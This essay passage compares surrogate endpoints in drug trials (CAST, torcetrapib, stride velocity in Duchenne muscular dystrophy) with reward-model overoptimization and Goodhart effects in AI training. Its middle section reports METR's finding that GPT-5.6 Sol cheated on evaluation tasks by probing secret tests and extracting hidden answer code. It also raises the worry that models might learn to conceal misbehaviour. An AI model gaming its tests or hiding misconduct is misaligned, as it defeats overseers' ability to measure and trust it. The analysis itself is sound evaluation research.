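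In one of Neth's examples, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$ matter equally, resources limit them to $2^x+2^y\le 20$, and the proxy counts only happiness. Suppose the optimizer uses spare resources before reducing beauty. From $x=y=3$, happiness can rise to 3.58 without reducing beauty, which raises the total from 6 to 6.58. After that, more happiness means less beauty, and the total falls to 4.25. From $x=y=2$, the total rises from 4 to 6 and then falls to the same 4.25, still above where it started. Whether full optimization does more harm than no optimization therefore depends on the starting total.

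The weak point is the assumption of shared resources. It suits a policy that has a few hundred words for its answer, because flattery leaves less room for facts, but it suits drugs less well. Torcetrapib raised blood pressure through effects separate from its effect on HDL, so another drug could raise HDL just as much without that side effect. Neth also stresses that his results concern the long run, so they don't predict how soon the true outcome will start to fall. Both fields have incomplete proxies, but this shared structure shows only that failure is possible.

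All four of Goodhart's mechanisms have plausible examples in both fields, which strengthens the case for a shared mechanism. Even harm that the proxy doesn't measure has a counterpart in work on reward models, where the policy that Wang, Du and colleagues trained almost stopped answering factual questions without a visible drop in average gold reward.

In the best-known medical failures, the proxy was measured well, but doctors had the wrong theory about what changing it would do. The heart monitors in CAST counted extra beats well enough, and laboratories measured HDL correctly in the torcetrapib trial. A better heart monitor would not have saved anyone in CAST. With reward models, the theory is hardly in doubt, because an answer that people truly endorse is by definition what the developer wants. The measurement is at fault, since the model gives high scores to answers that people don't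 endorse. A larger reward model or more comparisons can reduce that error.

Unlike a drug, a policy also learns from its scores. This makes reward models more vulnerable in one way, because training can find errors that nobody would have met by chance. It also gives developers a remedy, since they can label the policy's new answers and retrain the reward model. Two less famous examples from drug development are therefore closer to reward models than CAST is. Docking programs score molecules wrongly in much the same way as reward models score answers wrongly, and the molecule generators in the study by Renz and colleagues learned from their scores.

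The four acts of selection in CAST applied less than 2.4 nats of pressure, while reinforcement learning often moves a policy by tens of nats. Neth expects AI systems to face still more pressure as developers use more computing power. If selection this light went badly wrong, heavier selection should be more dangerous.

This reasoning fails because nats measure how far selection has shifted a set of options, not what months of flecainide do to a damaged heart. If nats were a fair common scale, reward models would seem far safer than surrogates, because gold reward in the experiment by Wang, Liu and Blanchet kept improving under PPO up to 27 nats, more than ten times the total for CAST. No other measure of pressure covers both a dose and a training run, so nobody can tell whether the pressures are similar.

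The medical record therefore can't be used to estimate how often reward models fail or where their turning points lie. It is more useful for identifying which kinds of evidence to distrust. Before CAST, doctors had a strong correlation in ordinary patients, a plausible mechanism and a pilot study in which the proxy responded well. A developer who has only good accuracy on held-out comparisons and a rising proxy reward has no more reason for confidence than those doctors had.

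### Stride velocity in Duchenne muscular dystrophy

Algorithms now calculate some trial endpoints, which makes those endpoints more like reward models. Duchenne muscular dystrophy is an inherited disease that destroys muscle, and most patients lose the ability to walk between the ages of 8 and 14. Trials have often measured how far a patient can walk in six minutes, but the result depends on how he feels that day. Alternatively, he can wear an ankle sensor at home for weeks. Software picks out each stride, calculates its speed and reports the 95th centile, the speed that only 5% of strides exceed.

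The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification Opinion for Stride velocity 95th centile as primary endpoint* (2023) accepts this measure for patients aged 4 and over who can still walk, if established tests support the result. When Poleur, Tychon and colleagues reviewed the field in *Real-world walking speed as a digital biomarker and outcome measure* (2026), the FDA had not validated any measure of real-world walking speed.

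The truth standard depends on which claim about the sensor is in question:

| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It measures speed correctly | Motion-capture room, 8 healthy people | 98.7% of strides detected, with a typical error of about 1 cm per second in fast walking |
| Its results are repeatable | 52 patients measured a month apart | Intraclass correlation 0.97 |
| Patients with higher scores walk further in six minutes | 107 patients | Correlation 0.66 |
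| Changes in the score match changes on established tests | Patients followed for up to a year | "Rather poor" correlation |
| It responds to an effective treatment | 11 patients starting steroids, no control group | Faster strides at 3 and 6 months |

There is excellent evidence that the sensor measures speed, but weak evidence that a change in speed matters to patients. The agency accepted the measure mainly because it could replace the six-minute walk, which is itself a proxy with a limited record. Rabbia, Guridi Ormazabal and colleagues (2024) note in *Stride Velocity 95th Centile Detects Decline in Ambulatory Function Over Shorter Intervals* that the pivotal trials using the six-minute walk or the other main walking scale had not shown a significant difference between treated and untreated patients. In their data, changes in stride velocity and the six-minute walk over 48 weeks had a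 correlation of 0.44, but with only 15 patients, the true correlation could be zero.

Walking speed is part of how a patient functions, so a large change in stride velocity arguably matters without being checked against another outcome. For small changes, someone has to decide how much speed makes a difference to daily life. The developer proposed 0.10 to 0.20 metres per second, but the European Medicines Agency did not accept this. Four patients whose doctors considered them improved had lost an average of 0.175 metres per second. The agency also found that patients and carers seemed to care more about climbing stairs, moving without help and fatigue than about top speed. The developer still planned to study whether stride velocity predicts later milestones in the disease.

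Unlike a stopwatch time, the algorithm's score can improve just because a boy takes fewer slow strides. Suppose he takes 1,000 strides a day, 900 of them slow and 100 spread evenly between 1.5 and 2.0 metres per second. Fifty strides, or 5%, exceed 1.75, so his score is 1.75. If he tires and skips 500 of the slow strides, 5% of the remaining 500 is 25 strides, which exceed 1.875, and his score rises by 0.125. He is no faster and walks about half as much, yet the improvement is larger than the 0.10 that the developer considered meaningful. Reporting total distance as well would expose this. Habits do affect the real measure, which differed by about 7% between weekdays and weekends, roughly as much as patients lost in six months.

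No dose comparison in these sources has properly tested stride velocity. SPITFIRE, the trial that Rabbia and colleagues analysed, came closest. It randomized boys to placebo, a low dose of taldefgrobep alfa, or a dose three to five times as high. But only 47 boys had usable sensor data, and the drug didn't work, so the researchers pooled the groups. With an ineffective drug, the trial couldn't show whether stride velocity responds to effective treatment.

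DELIVER tests zeleciment rostudirsen, which helps muscle make dystrophin, the protein these patients lack. *Zeleciment rostudirsen significantly increased dystrophin protein levels and led to functional improvement* (Flanigan, Deconinck and colleagues) reports that 54 participants first received ascending doses or placebo. The doses ranged from 0.7 to 40 mg/kg, according to NeurologyLive. In this kind of trial, later groups get the higher doses, so participants aren't randomly assigned to a dose. The groups were also tiny, and the 18-month results for 20 mg/kg come from six participants (NeurologyLive, 2025).

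The investigators then randomized 32 more participants three to one to 20 mg/kg or placebo, so about eight received placebo. Average dystrophin rose from 0.83% to 5.46% of normal, while stride velocity and the other functional measures showed only "trends" towards improvement. For the functional measures, the developer, Dyne Therapeutics, announced a comparison with placebo patients pooled from all the groups (Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy, 2025). This stage tested one dose, so it can't show how function changes as the dose rises.

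The dystrophin results may also reflect a selection effect. Clinical Trials Arena had earlier reported a gain of 8.72 percentage points at 20 mg/kg, almost twice the 4.6-point gain in the later group. The two figures may not be directly comparable. But if the company chose the dose partly because its first few patients did unusually well, we should expect a smaller gain in later patients.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

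Patients can sometimes look for ways to fool the device that measures a drug's effect, though the drug itself can't. Poleur and colleagues point out that a patient might walk faster than usual to seem capable, or more slowly to qualify for an attractive trial. AI systems can now exploit their scorers far more effectively.

METR, an organization that tests AI systems, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

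METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than with any public model it had evaluated in the same setup. The result depends on what happens to these attempts:

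| How METR treats detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though all three come from the same runs. To see why, suppose a model attempts 20 of the longest tasks in the test. It solves 8 honestly, cheats on 6 and fails the other 6. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the cheating attempts are left out, and 70% if they count as successes. At 40%, these tasks are beyond the model's 50% horizon. At 57% or 70%, they are within it, and the horizon has to be extrapolated because the test has no longer tasks.

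The true outcome here is how well the model would do if it could not cheat, and none of the three rules measures that. Counting cheating as failure gives too low a figure if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. It gives too high a figure if enough cheating escaped detection. Excluding the attempts resembles leaving out patients who missed their haemoglobin target, because the remaining tasks are no longer a fair sample. METR found that this removed all the data for several informative long tasks. It considers none of the estimates robust, and relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. (OpenAI supplied those scores and had to approve the post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.)

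A model that finds the expected answer can get full marks without doing the task. This looks like the adversarial Goodhart that Gao and colleagues expected to be absent from their experiments. Their curves describe a proxy that gradually becomes less reliable as the policy changes, whereas here the score may jump. METR's evaluation doesn't show when such jumps begin, because METR tested one model and did not vary the optimization pressure. METR also believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

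The rate of detected cheating could become a misleading proxy. If developers train a model until METR finds little cheating, the model might have learned either honesty or concealment. METR makes a similar point about misbehaviour in general. It was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, and could become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

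### Several randomized doses with both outcomes reported

Reward-model experiments measure the proxy and the true outcome at many points as optimization increases. Drug researchers could do something similar by randomizing patients to placebo and at least three fixed doses, then reporting the surrogate and the clinical outcome for every group. A plot of both against dose would show whether the true outcome stops improving, or gets worse, while the surrogate still improves.

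Companies can test several doses of a drug on a surrogate but seldom on survival, mainly because survival trials need many more patients. Detecting a difference between 4% and 5% mortality, as in ACCORD, takes about 6,700 patients per group, or about 27,000 for a trial with four groups. Detecting a change of half a standard deviation in a blood marker takes only about 63 patients per group, or 250 in all. Both calculations use an 80% chance of detecting the effect and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

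Investigators can reduce the cost by fitting one curve through all the doses instead of comparing each pair, although this requires an assumption about the curve's shape. They can also follow patients through routine health records after the trial ends, or drop a clearly inferior dose. Even so, the full design makes most sense for drugs that millions of people will take.

Trials in rare diseases need a different compromise. If changes in stride velocity vary as much as in the study by Rabbia and colleagues, detecting a drug that halves the decline over 48 weeks would take about 80 boys per group, or 320 for placebo and three doses. A 12-week trial would need about 250 per group because the decline is still small by then. The sensor can therefore show an early decline even though a trial that short is impractical. Gene therapies are harder still. Ayupova, Solovyeva and colleagues (2025), in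 *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases*, note that doctors often give them only once, which rules out the usual ways of adjusting a dose.

Ethics limits which doses a trial can test. Investigators may not give patients a dose they expect to be worse just to complete a dose-response curve. They can more easily justify a dose below the planned one when nobody knows which is better. A group on a lower dose would have been useful in the verubecestat trials, where even the lowest dose tested removed most of the amyloid-beta. An independent committee should be able to stop one dose without ending the whole trial, and investigators should publish the results for the stopped group. Where an effective treatment already exists, a placebo group may be unacceptable. Without one, the trial could compare doses with each other but could not show how much the lowest dose helps.

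### Human and delayed outcomes at several KL levels

Developers of language models could follow medicine in insisting on real outcomes. They would save versions of a policy at several KL distances from the reference policy, including some beyond the peak in gold reward. People would then compare each version's answers with the reference policy's, without knowing which version they were reading. OpenAI's early summarization study did something similar for short texts, but the method matters most for long or technical answers, where readers are more likely to miss errors.

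This takes much less work than a mortality trial. With the same 80% chance of detection, distinguishing a 60% win rate from a 65% one takes about 1,500 comparisons per version, or about 120 hours at five minutes each. Distinguishing 60% from 62% takes about 9,300 comparisons and 780 hours per version, so four versions would need about 3,100 hours. Difficult answers would take longer to judge and require experts.

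A gold model can reduce the number of human ratings needed if people check a random sample of its scores at each KL level. Suppose the average gold score has risen by 1.2 points, but in the sample, human ratings on the same scale have risen by 0.4 points less than gold scores. The corrected gain is 0.8 points. A small sample is enough while the gold model agrees closely with people. If its errors become large and erratic at high KL, the sample has to grow.

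Ratings can be useful even if they are imprecise. Neth discusses stopping as soon as the true outcome gets worse, which requires knowing only the direction of the change. Near a flat peak, establishing even the direction takes many ratings, but stopping slightly late there makes the true outcome only a little worse.

Ratings made on the spot still favor answers that only look right. For some tasks, developers could randomly assign consenting users to model versions at different KL levels and measure later outcomes, such as whether code still works after a month or whether a student passes a test that the tutor model had no access to. The delay is a serious drawback because a company may replace its model before the results arrive. Users also differ in what they do with an answer, so delayed outcomes would be noisier than ratings and require larger samples.

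An over-optimized policy may give confident false information, so an experiment should not expose users who need medical or legal advice to it. Developers can ask paid raters who know the risk to judge the most heavily optimized versions. To measure delayed outcomes, they would have to use only versions they have reason to think are safe, choose tasks where a bad answer does little damage, and agree in advance when to stop. As in drug trials, there would then be no data on delayed outcomes at the most dangerous levels of pressure.
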